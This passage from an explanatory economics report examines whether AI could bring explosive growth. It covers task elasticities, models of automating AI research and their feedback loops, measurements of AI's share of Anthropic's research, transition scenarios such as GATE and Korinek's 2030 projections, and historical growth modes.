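The other disputed number is σ. Besides Alwyn Young's estimate, Jones and Tonetti cite two sources on the elasticity between capital and labour. A review of many studies gives a preferred average of 0.3, and another recent paper gives estimates between 0.5 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for σ because, when machines get cheaper, firms both use them more in the tasks machines already do and give them new tasks. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour include both responses, while σ covers only the first.

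Computers provide separate evidence that tasks are not substitutes. If tasks were substitutes, the share of business income that goes to computers should have grown as computing became much cheaper. The number of transistors on a chip has risen by a factor of about 50 million since the 1970s, but that share in the US fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, after rising in the late 1990s.

That fall supports an elasticity below one, but it is surprisingly small. If firms had used computers only for a fixed set of tasks and σ were 0.3, a hundredfold increase in computing relative to output would have cut the share by a factor of more than 40,000. Firms evidently kept finding new uses for computers almost as fast as existing uses became cheap. A calculation that fixes the list of tasks, such as the one that gives 1% for free software, could therefore miss most of the eventual gain.

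None of this evidence covers an economy in which machines do nearly everything. Once a scarce task took up 90% of their spending, people might find ways around it, or discover that it was even harder to replace than they had thought. Jones and Tonetti's main value fell during 2026, from 0.5 in their January slides, also titled *Past Automation and Future AI*, to 0.3 in the March draft and, according to Bayesian Investor, 0.2 in a later version.

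The choice of σ hardly matters for software, since raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the gain only from 0.5% to 2%. If machines took over 99% of the economy, the same change would increase the gain from threefold to a hundredfold. The evidence on σ is therefore good enough to rule out explosive growth from free software alone, but not to estimate how rich an economy would become if people did only the last 1% of the work.

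## Could automating research bring the change before AI is general?

Research and development makes up only about 3% of the economy, as Benjamin Jones (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. An AI system that could do all of it, but couldn't drive a lorry or look after a toddler, would be narrow because it would cover few of the economy's tasks. The cost-saving formula that forecasters use for narrow AI implies that making research free would raise output once, by about 3%. But the formula leaves out the ideas that research produces, and through those ideas automating research could change the growth rate while people still did nearly all other work.

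AI research is a much smaller field, and some economists think that automating it could be enough to bring the change. Better AI would do more research, which would produce better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and on what research needs besides thinking.

### When ideas get harder to find

Rich countries have far more researchers than they had a century ago, but their technology improves at about the same pace. In 1995 Charles Jones explained this with what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. In this model research drives growth, but in the long run the pace depends on how fast the population grows. The central equation is

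g = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

where A is the level of technology, g is its yearly growth rate, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If λ is 1 and β is 3, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but doubling the level of technology cuts it to an eighth. Keeping growth constant then takes eight times as many researchers each time technology doubles.

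Constant growth therefore requires the number of researchers to keep rising, and in the long run

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth in the number of researchers

Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about 1/3 for the whole economy. At that ratio, technology can improve by 2% a year only if research effort grows by 6% a year, doubling every 12 years. A country can manage this for a while by moving more of its people into research. But eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology improves by a third of a percent a year.

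If machines can do all research but people are still needed to produce everything else, research effort grows with the number of machines, which grows with output. A 1% larger population supports 1% more machines, which raises technology by 1/3%. This raises output by another 1/3%, which allows more research machines and raises technology by a further 1/9%, then 1/27%, and so on. The gains in technology add up to 1/2%. Automating all research therefore raises the long-run growth of technology from one third of population growth to one half, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year in this example. If the population were constant, growth would still fade to zero.

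The years after automation could look very different from the long run. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. They use a lower estimate of the brain's computing power than Restrepo does. If the capacity of Nvidia chips in use keeps doubling every ten months, they could run 16 times as many virtual researchers after 40 months.

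With a λ/β of 1/3, a permanent sixteenfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology about 2.5 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. This would not permanently raise the growth rate, but if the gain arrived within a decade or two, people would experience it as extraordinary growth. The faster growth could also become permanent in practice. Trammell and Korinek point out that faster research would lead sooner to machines that can do all other work, so AI that automated only research might not stay narrow for long.

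### Why chips and software might be different

In that example, each round of gains is a third as large as the last because λ/β is 1/3. If the ratio were above one, each round would be larger than the last and growth would accelerate. The ratio for the whole economy is an average, and some technologies have improved much more easily than others.

The efficiency of computer chips has doubled about every 18 months for decades, while the number of people doing chip research has grown only a fifth as fast. Trammell and Korinek attribute all of this progress to chip research and infer a λ/β of about 5. That estimate would be too high if chip designers benefited a lot from advances in other industries.

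Software has a more direct effect. If AI does the research, halving the computing power each virtual researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many. A software loop could therefore keep accelerating even without new chips. The table gives Trammell and Korinek's figures for the whole economy and for chips, and the software estimates collected in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

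| Technology | λ/β, with the range where published |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.33 |
| Whole economy, if researchers' average ability stayed constant | 0.6 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) |
| Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) and 1.26 (0.73–2.09) |
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
| Chips | 5 |

The 0.6 figure comes from research by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that researchers' average ability fell as more people became researchers. A company running AI researchers could avoid this by copying its best model. That would raise the long-run effect of automating research from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth, but it wouldn't make growth explode.

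Most of the software estimates are too close to one to settle whether the loop would accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, about 65% for better chip designs alone, and 80% for building more chips. These odds are judgements, and they apply only once AI research has been automated.

Tadepalli argues that λ/β matters, but that AI must also both become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and learn new ones. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks left to people would become weak links, as they do in production. If AI only learned new tasks, a company would have to spread a fixed number of chips over more and more work.

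Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to estimate how quickly AI learns new tasks. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The calculation assumes that real AI research has a similar mix of long and short tasks, which nobody has shown.

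Each of the two conditions has a score, and software progress can keep accelerating by itself only if both scores are above one. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency score is low partly because AI companies have hired so quickly. Efficiency has improved fast, but OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, so each unit of research effort has achieved less than the raw progress suggests.

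When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of cases. This figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are rough and the data come from a period when people did most of the research. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. The more useful result is that efficiency was the lower score in 80% of cases, which suggests that software progress could stall even if AI learned to do nearly all AI research.

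### Feedback through the whole economy

AI researchers could also use the output of other industries, and other industries could use better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these connections in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* as a network of research sectors that includes software, chips and the rest of the economy. They call growth "explosive" if its percentage rate keeps rising, whether or not that rate has reached 30%.

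The network has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in another more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers run more AI workers. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of that output funds more research and computers. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

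A version with only one research sector shows how this works. If the population is constant, a condition that Trammell and Korinek derive amounts to

share of research tasks automated × λ/β > labour's remaining share of production

The left side is larger when more machines lead to more new technology. The right side is how much the fixed number of workers slows growth. Suppose labour starts with 60% of income and AI automates the same share of tasks in research and production. If λ/β is 1/3, growth becomes explosive only when AI does more than 64% of tasks. If all technology improved as easily as chips, λ/β would be 5 and the threshold would be 11%.

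Davidson and colleagues get a similarly low figure from their full network. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their summary of the research, puts the threshold at 13% of tasks if AI automates every sector equally. Automating 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. They also find that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production, so the low threshold depends heavily on chip research continuing to pay off as well as it has in the past.

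In their most striking simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years. This AI is still narrow by any count of tasks, since people do 95% of the tasks outside software research.

The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so the six years don't include the time needed to get there. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which rules out weak links. This assumption matters most in an economy where people still do 95% of the work. If AI did a million times as much of the tasks that account for 5% of costs, an elasticity of one would allow total output to double. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited amounts of those tasks would raise output by only about 5%.

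Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and call such bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset them. That is a reasonable defence of the mechanism, but it means 5% automation wouldn't be enough if it stayed at 5%. They also describe their result as "a statement about possibility" and note that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth.

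Besides land and energy, the time it takes to develop each generation of AI would also keep output from becoming infinite, as Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If a company needs at least a month to design, train and test each new AI system, it can build at most 12 generations a year, and 12 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, however large each is. Growth could reach infinity only if the time per generation shrank towards zero. Ord's argument doesn't rule out growth that accelerates for years, but it suggests that the dates at which these models reach infinity shouldn't be read as forecasts.

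### Bottlenecks inside research

Research is a collection of tasks, and AI may not be able to do all of them. Developing a cancer drug involves reading papers and designing molecules, but also growing cells, treating animals and waiting to see whether patients get better. Benjamin Jones models research with the same formula economists use to combine tasks in production. He starts from data showing that about a third of research spending goes on things other than people, such as instruments, materials and buildings.

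Suppose machines became infinitely good at everything this third pays for, but people still did the rest. With an elasticity of 0.5 between research tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of the machines' work, because better software doesn't make a particle accelerator cheaper, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. These gains are larger than those in the earlier table for production because Benjamin Jones assumes that a laboratory can move the money it saves to the remaining tasks.

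AI could speed up research much more by taking over human tasks. The next table gives the fastest possible progress if machines are infinitely good at everything they do.

| Human research tasks taken over by AI | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. Past that point, greater intelligence can partly make up for taking over fewer tasks, and vice versa. Machines have to become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of human tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it takes over 80%.

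The elasticity of 0.5 comes from a study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who found it typical of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They estimated it from differences between the people on research teams, so it may not describe how well machines can substitute for people. But experience with computers also suggests that speeding up one research task speeds up research as a whole by much less. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times faster than they used to.

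The table also shows only the initial speed-ups. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the growth rate then falls back, as it does in the semi-endogenous model.

Benjamin Jones expects the effect to vary by field. Superintelligent machines could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, but they might do much less for drug development or particle physics. This partly supports Davidson and colleagues, whose argument requires full automation only in software research. But AI researchers also need chips to train models and find out whether their ideas work. If a company had ten times as many virtual researchers and the same number of chips for experiments, most of them might have to wait their turn. Tadepalli cites estimates of how well computing power and research labour can replace each other that range from not at all to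 easily, so it is unclear how much a shortage of chips would slow research.

Data could be another bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek suggest that language models improved quickly partly because developers found ways to use the huge stock of text on the internet. Further progress may require records of what people learn at work, such as how a mechanic traces a fault. The supply of that information grows with the economy, so even millions of AI researchers as capable as Einstein could have to wait for ordinary businesses to produce it.

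Some research also has to be done in sequence. If each trial takes five years and its design depends on the results of the one before, ten trials take fifty years no matter how many researchers there are. In the most extreme version of this argument, which Trammell and Korinek trace to another family of growth models, growth has a maximum rate however many researchers there are. Automation would then bring growth to that maximum sooner but couldn't make it explode. They note that faster computers might raise the maximum, and that nobody yet knows by how much.

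Competition could slow innovation even if research became technically easy. A firm that spends $100 million developing a better battery expects to earn the money back before a rival makes a better one. If AI shortened that period from ten years to six months, the firm might not make the investment. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which growth falls when AI speeds up one of two stages of innovation, because the firms that do the other stage lose their profits sooner. The argument is weaker if AI also makes research much cheaper, since a cheap invention needs less time to pay for itself. It also matters less for research that governments or charities pay for.

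### How much AI research machines do now

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI. At the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

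Tadepalli describes how Anthropic got these figures. The company divided its research into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. It then rated how far AI had automated each category, using internal messages and other records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems helped to judge AI-generated work. Anthropic also hasn't published the list of categories or their individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the total.

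The index is good evidence that AI's role grew very quickly in six months, but it doesn't measure how much faster research became. Even if the 26% cost nothing and took no time, and staff moved to the remaining work, research would be only about 1.8 times as fast under Benjamin Jones's formula. The actual gain could be smaller because people still supervise the 26%, or larger because AI also helps with most of the rest. Anthropic judged in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

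Research also requires people to decide what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude's ability to do this by comparing it with human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing a good next step is easier than planning a whole project, because someone else has already chosen the question and done the work up to that point.

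Researchers reported in July 2026 that AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, can do the engineering in AI research but struggle with other critical parts of it. When the researchers repeated the test with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, it failed in the same ways.

This may help explain how Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research work without the company's research going twice as fast, because the parts agents do badly still need people. The researchers call their evidence early. It describes the models of mid-2026, so it doesn't show how long the weakness will last.

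Tadepalli considers the most important unknown to be how quickly AI is becoming more efficient at research tasks it can already do, and none of these results measures it. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software progress could keep accelerating by itself, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%.

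## How do economists model the years between narrow and general AI?

If AI takes over people's work gradually, an economy could spend years somewhere between narrow and general AI. Some forecasts skip those years. RAND, an American research organisation, compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. GDP grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster, on average, in the second world. The comparison indicates how much growth could differ, but not how an economy would get from one world to the other.

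To model the transition at an insurance company, for example, a forecaster needs to know when AI will be able to assess claims, how soon the company will use it, whether there will be enough chips and data centres to run it, and what the people who now assess claims will do afterwards. A delay at any of these points can hold back growth. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek says that AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

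Korinek helped build two of the main transition models. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how output and wages change as machines take over harder and harder tasks. Korinek and colleagues also built the 2030 scenarios whose cost savings were given earlier in this report. A third model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), focuses on computing power.

| | Korinek and Suh | GATE | Korinek and colleagues |
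|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Rises on a fixed schedule | Depends on computing power | An assumption, different in each scenario |
| When firms use it | As soon as it pays | As soon as it pays | An assumption, different in each scenario |
| New capital | Comes from people's savings | Costs more the faster firms build it | Grows when the return on capital rises |
| Displaced workers | Change tasks at once | Change tasks at once, or never work again | Search for new jobs, sometimes for a long time |

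### Tasks that fall in order of difficulty

Korinek and Suh divide work into much smaller pieces than most economists do. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. Korinek and Suh rank these pieces by how much computing a machine needs to do them, from adding a column of numbers, which needs very little, to walking over rough ground, which needs a lot. In their model, machines can do every piece that needs less than a certain amount of computing, and that amount rises steadily as computers improve.

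What happens next depends on whether the tasks people do have a maximum difficulty. The human brain has finite abilities, so there may be one, in which case machines will eventually pass it. But if there is an endless tail of harder tasks, people will always have work that machines can't do. Societies could also create such a tail by deciding that only people may be priests, judges or lawmakers.

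Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. They base their dates for full automation on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
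| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks within a few years, then a long tail | Grows fast at first, then more slowly | Collapse, then start to recover after about nine years |

In these simulations, "collapse" means that a worker ends up earning no more than a machine that does the same work. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, that is a pay cut of almost two-thirds.

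The 18% growth rate is less certain than the direction of the results. It depends on $1 of capital producing 50 cents of output a year and a tenth of capital wearing out each year. It also depends on people saving 56% of output in the long run, a rate that high because Korinek and Suh assume people respond strongly to the high return on saving. If people saved 30%, the same economy would grow by only 5% a year.

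### Why wages rise and then fall

An earlier example added machines but kept the share of tasks they could do fixed. In the next table, that share grows while the number of machines stays at ten per worker. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and a machine is as good as a person at any task it can do. Output, pay and the number of people on each task all start at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | People on each remaining task | Machines on each automated task | Output | Pay | Labour share |
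|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | 20 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 14.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 5 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 10 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |

When 50% of tasks are automated, machines are plentiful but work that only people can do is in short supply, so that work is valuable. Automating another task puts idle machines to use and frees people for the tasks that limit output. Both effects raise output, and pay rises with it.

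When a task is automated, its workers also move into the remaining tasks. Once 70% of tasks are automated, this crowding starts to lower pay by more than the gain in output raises it. At 90%, people are almost as plentiful in their tasks as machines are in theirs, so employers have little reason to pay extra for a person. Pay falls back to 1 at 91%, where an extra person adds only as much output as an extra machine, even though 9% of tasks still need people.

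Building more machines makes human work scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's example, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year. If it shrinks by 9%, wages grow by 18%. If it shrinks faster than that, investment can't keep up and wage growth falls. Wages grow by only 6% a year if the share shrinks by 15%, and they collapse if it shrinks by more than 18%.

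After a burst of automation, wages collapse because AI learns tasks faster than firms can build machines. A worker could lose most of their pay in the second year. After about nine years, firms have built enough machines, and wages recover as the long tail of tasks still done by humans becomes valuable again.

The result depends on what else is scarce. When Korinek and Suh add minerals in fixed supply, which earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. The shortage makes new machines less productive, so people stop adding machines before human work becomes scarce again. Automating research has the opposite effect, raising returns to both workers and owners.

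### From investment to computing power and back

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines improve on a schedule that nobody in the economy can change. In reality, companies spend more on AI when they expect it to be profitable, and that spending affects how soon AI can do the next task. Compute-driven models include this link between spending and progress.

Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind in 2023, and *GATE* takes one of its main ideas, the "FLOP gap", from him. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The gap is how much more computing it takes to train an AI system that can do every task than to train one that begins to affect the economy noticeably. Within the gap, each tenfold increase in computing automates the same number of additional tasks.

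The length of the transition depends on the gap between the computing needed for a system that starts to affect the economy and for one that can do everything. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, estimates that the computing used to train leading models, adjusted for better software, was growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, a millionfold gap would take six years to close and a thousandfold gap would take three. Nobody has measured the gap, so GATE lets users choose its size from a wide range.

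The loop in GATE begins when companies invest in chips, in research into better chips and in research into better software. A software improvement makes every existing chip more useful, while a hardware improvement helps only the chips that companies build afterwards. Spending twice as much in a year buys less than twice as many chips, since a new chip factory takes roughly two years to build and its suppliers need time to expand. About 30% of the stock of computing wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

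The economy has to divide its computing between training larger models, which lets AI do new tasks, and running existing models, which provides more "digital workers" for the tasks AI can already do. If one digital claims assessor needs 5 units of computing, 5,000 units provide a thousand of them. Companies can also make up for a smaller model, up to a point, by letting it run longer on a hard problem.

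Finally, digital workers, people, buildings and equipment produce output, and part of that output pays for more computing. GATE treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks left to people slow growth.

Tasks that AI can't yet do slow growth less than the model's developers expected. Potlogea and Ho report that in the default simulation, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, projects growth of 2 to 20 times the historical average of 3% during the period of automation. It also projects that the world will build enough computing to automate most tasks within two decades, even under conservative assumptions about research.

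Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: AI developers earn only part of the value of their research, investors think there is an even chance that AI will never get past 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their task never find another. With all three, the model still gives growth of 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth passes 30% a year around full automation.

These results deserve much less weight because the first step of the loop is badly wrong. GATE puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, half of what all the world's workers earn in a year. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres. They also think the default simulation's 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. The obstacles to investment reduce initial spending from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is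 still far above actual spending.

One reason GATE overestimates investment is that a single planner makes all the decisions and, in the default version, knows in advance that AI will eventually do everything. Real investors don't know this, and they compete with one another. With less investment, automation would come later, and the economy would also have fewer digital workers at every stage of it, so growth when AI can do 30% of tasks would be lower than GATE predicts.

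GATE also overstates growth by assuming that software can do physical work without robots, and understates it by leaving out technological progress outside AI. Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions, which seems right. The more believable lesson is the qualitative one that growth can speed up a lot well before AI can do everything, provided that computing power grows quickly and people can move to other work.

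### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues avoid the problem of predicting investment in AI by making AI's progress an assumption. Each of their scenarios consists of five paths:

- the share of all tasks that AI can help with or do
- the share of that work in which people actually use AI
- the saving each time they use it
- the share of uses in which AI replaces the worker instead of helping
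- the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI takes over

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI able to affect 14% of tasks and people using it for 10% of that work. The table gives the assumptions for 2030 and then the results. The baseline is an economy without AI that grows by 2% a year, with a labour share of 60% and unemployment of 3.8%. "Cognitive" jobs are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers.

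| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per use | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Uses in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **GDP compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Labour share** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
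| **Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Pay in other jobs compared with no AI** | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Unemployment** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. If AI halves the cost of reviewing a contract, firms order only about 40% more reviews, so they need fewer reviewers and some have to find work elsewhere.

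Finding new work is slow, and in the extreme scenario the barriers to changing occupation are about four times as high as usual because so many people are looking at once. Unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9%, partly because employers take time to cut pay. If pay adjusted immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6%, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI.

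The supply of capital, which depends on how quickly people build data centres and other equipment, matters almost as much as AI itself. The main version of the model assumes that investors provide 3% more capital for every 1% increase in what firms pay to use it. If they provided only 1% more, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher than without AI and the average wage would be 9% lower. If they provided as much as firms wanted at the old price, GDP would be 43% higher and the average wage 30% higher.

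In the main version of the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer worth 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has used the scenario to argue that governments should prepare to spend.

The researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 to see which scenario the public expects. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a new kind of job. They then ran the answers through the model instead of asking respondents to forecast growth themselves.

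The median respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40% of what it can do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job. The median result is growth of 5.3% a year and GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions vary widely, though. About 30% of respondents think AI will save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% think it will cut the time by at least half.

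The survey is better evidence about what people think AI will do than about growth. Few respondents could have known what their answers implied for GDP. The growth figures also come only from the 3,259 people who answered every question, and they may follow AI more closely than the other respondents.

Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, although a recession or another shock could hide the early signs.

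### Rapid growth without a new growth regime

In the extreme scenario, AI does only 30% of the economy's tasks in 2030, yet GDP grows by 15.4% a year. This is consistent with the earlier finding that tasks left to people limit output, because they limit how high output can go, and the growth rate depends on how fast output is approaching that limit.

Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and has plenty of machines. If machines go from doing 30% of tasks to 40% in one year, the people who were spread over 70% of tasks can concentrate on 60%, and output rises by 17%. If the same progress takes ten years, output rises by the same total, but growth averages 1.6% a year.

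The extreme scenario is a large, one-time increase in the level of GDP within a few years. If AI stopped improving and spreading in 2030, then under Korinek and colleagues' equations, GDP would keep rising for a while as displaced workers found jobs, until it was about 43% higher than without AI. Growth would then return to roughly 2%.

In the model, growth would eventually slow even if AI kept improving, because AI can do only cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, but extending their paths with the same formulas gives a rough idea of what would follow. The figures below assume that displaced workers find new jobs immediately and that the saving per use keeps growing at the same pace.

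| Period | Average GDP growth | GDP at the end, compared with no AI | Labour share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030–2032 | 23% a year | 2.1 times | 34% |
| 2032–2035 | 13% a year | 2.8 times | 30% |
| 2035–2040 | 6% a year | 3.4 times | 33% |
| Long run | 2% a year | 5.7 times | 49% |

The boom in this economy ends when AI has spread through cognitive work and the remaining physical work limits growth, though someone living through the early 2030s would have good reason to think that growth had changed permanently. The labour share recovers after the boom, because cognitive tasks have become so cheap that people spend most of their money on other things.

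Korinek describes growth regimes by their scarcest input, which was land before the Industrial Revolution and has been labour since. General AI and capable robots would change the regime, because labour would no longer be the scarcest input. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios with full automation, reinvestment alone would keep the economy growing by 18% a year even if technology stopped improving, and the labour share would not recover.

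The extreme scenario could still be the beginning of such a change. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which could let AI do physical work before the boom ended. They also leave out most of the feedback through which AI could speed up its own development. Their model therefore can't show whether 15% growth in 2030 would fade or continue, and GDP figures from 2030 couldn't show it either.

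## What do economic history and current data say about a change of regime?

Growth has changed regime before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) estimates that world output took about 900 years to double when most people were farmers, a growth rate of less than 0.1% a year. The most recent doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, or 3.7% a year, according to figures in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). Forecasters who expect general AI to bring another change of regime often cite this acceleration. Doubters cite US income per person, which has grown at much the same pace since the 1870s.

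### How growth sped up

Hanson started with 54 estimates of world output going back two million years and looked for a few periods of steady growth, which he called modes, that could reproduce them. In his preferred version, three modes were enough.

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
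| Industry | 6.3 years | About AD 2020 |

Industry's date is so late because Hanson's formula allows a gradual transition from one growth mode to the next. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If a new mode sped up growth by a similar factor, world output would double every one to two weeks. Hanson thought this could happen within a century, and mentioned computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause.

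The estimate in weeks deserves little weight, since it extrapolates from two transitions. Hanson got doubling times between 18 days and four years with a different formula that fitted the data almost as well. The equations in his preferred version imply that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. In the December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

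Roodman instead treated the past 12,000 years as one long acceleration. Leaving out random shocks such as the Black Death, his model is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is steady. Roodman's fitted curve implies a B of about 0.56, so a world economy ten times as large grows about 3.6 times as fast.

Growth like this reaches infinity on a definite date. If output takes 100 years to double, then 50, then 25, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. When Roodman ran his model forward from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. He takes the result as a sign that growth is unstable and could end in an explosion or a collapse, though he doesn't expect output to become infinite. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up to the model, output soared and then crashed.

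Roodman also tested his model against history by fitting it to the data before a given date and simulating what came next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and it was again unusually high in 1870 and 1913. Growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model implies. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks more like a break with the past than part of a smooth curve, and the acceleration seems to have stalled.

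A likely reason for the stall is that extra output stopped leading to larger populations. For most of history, better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, which improved farming again. In the last century or so, families have had fewer children as they have grown richer. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. AI could restart the loop, because an economy could use extra output to create more AI workers.

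The early data behind all these curves are poor. Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BC is an estimated four million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 each. Hanson's hunting mode depends on two population estimates for the entire period before 10,000 BC, both drawn from work on human origins.

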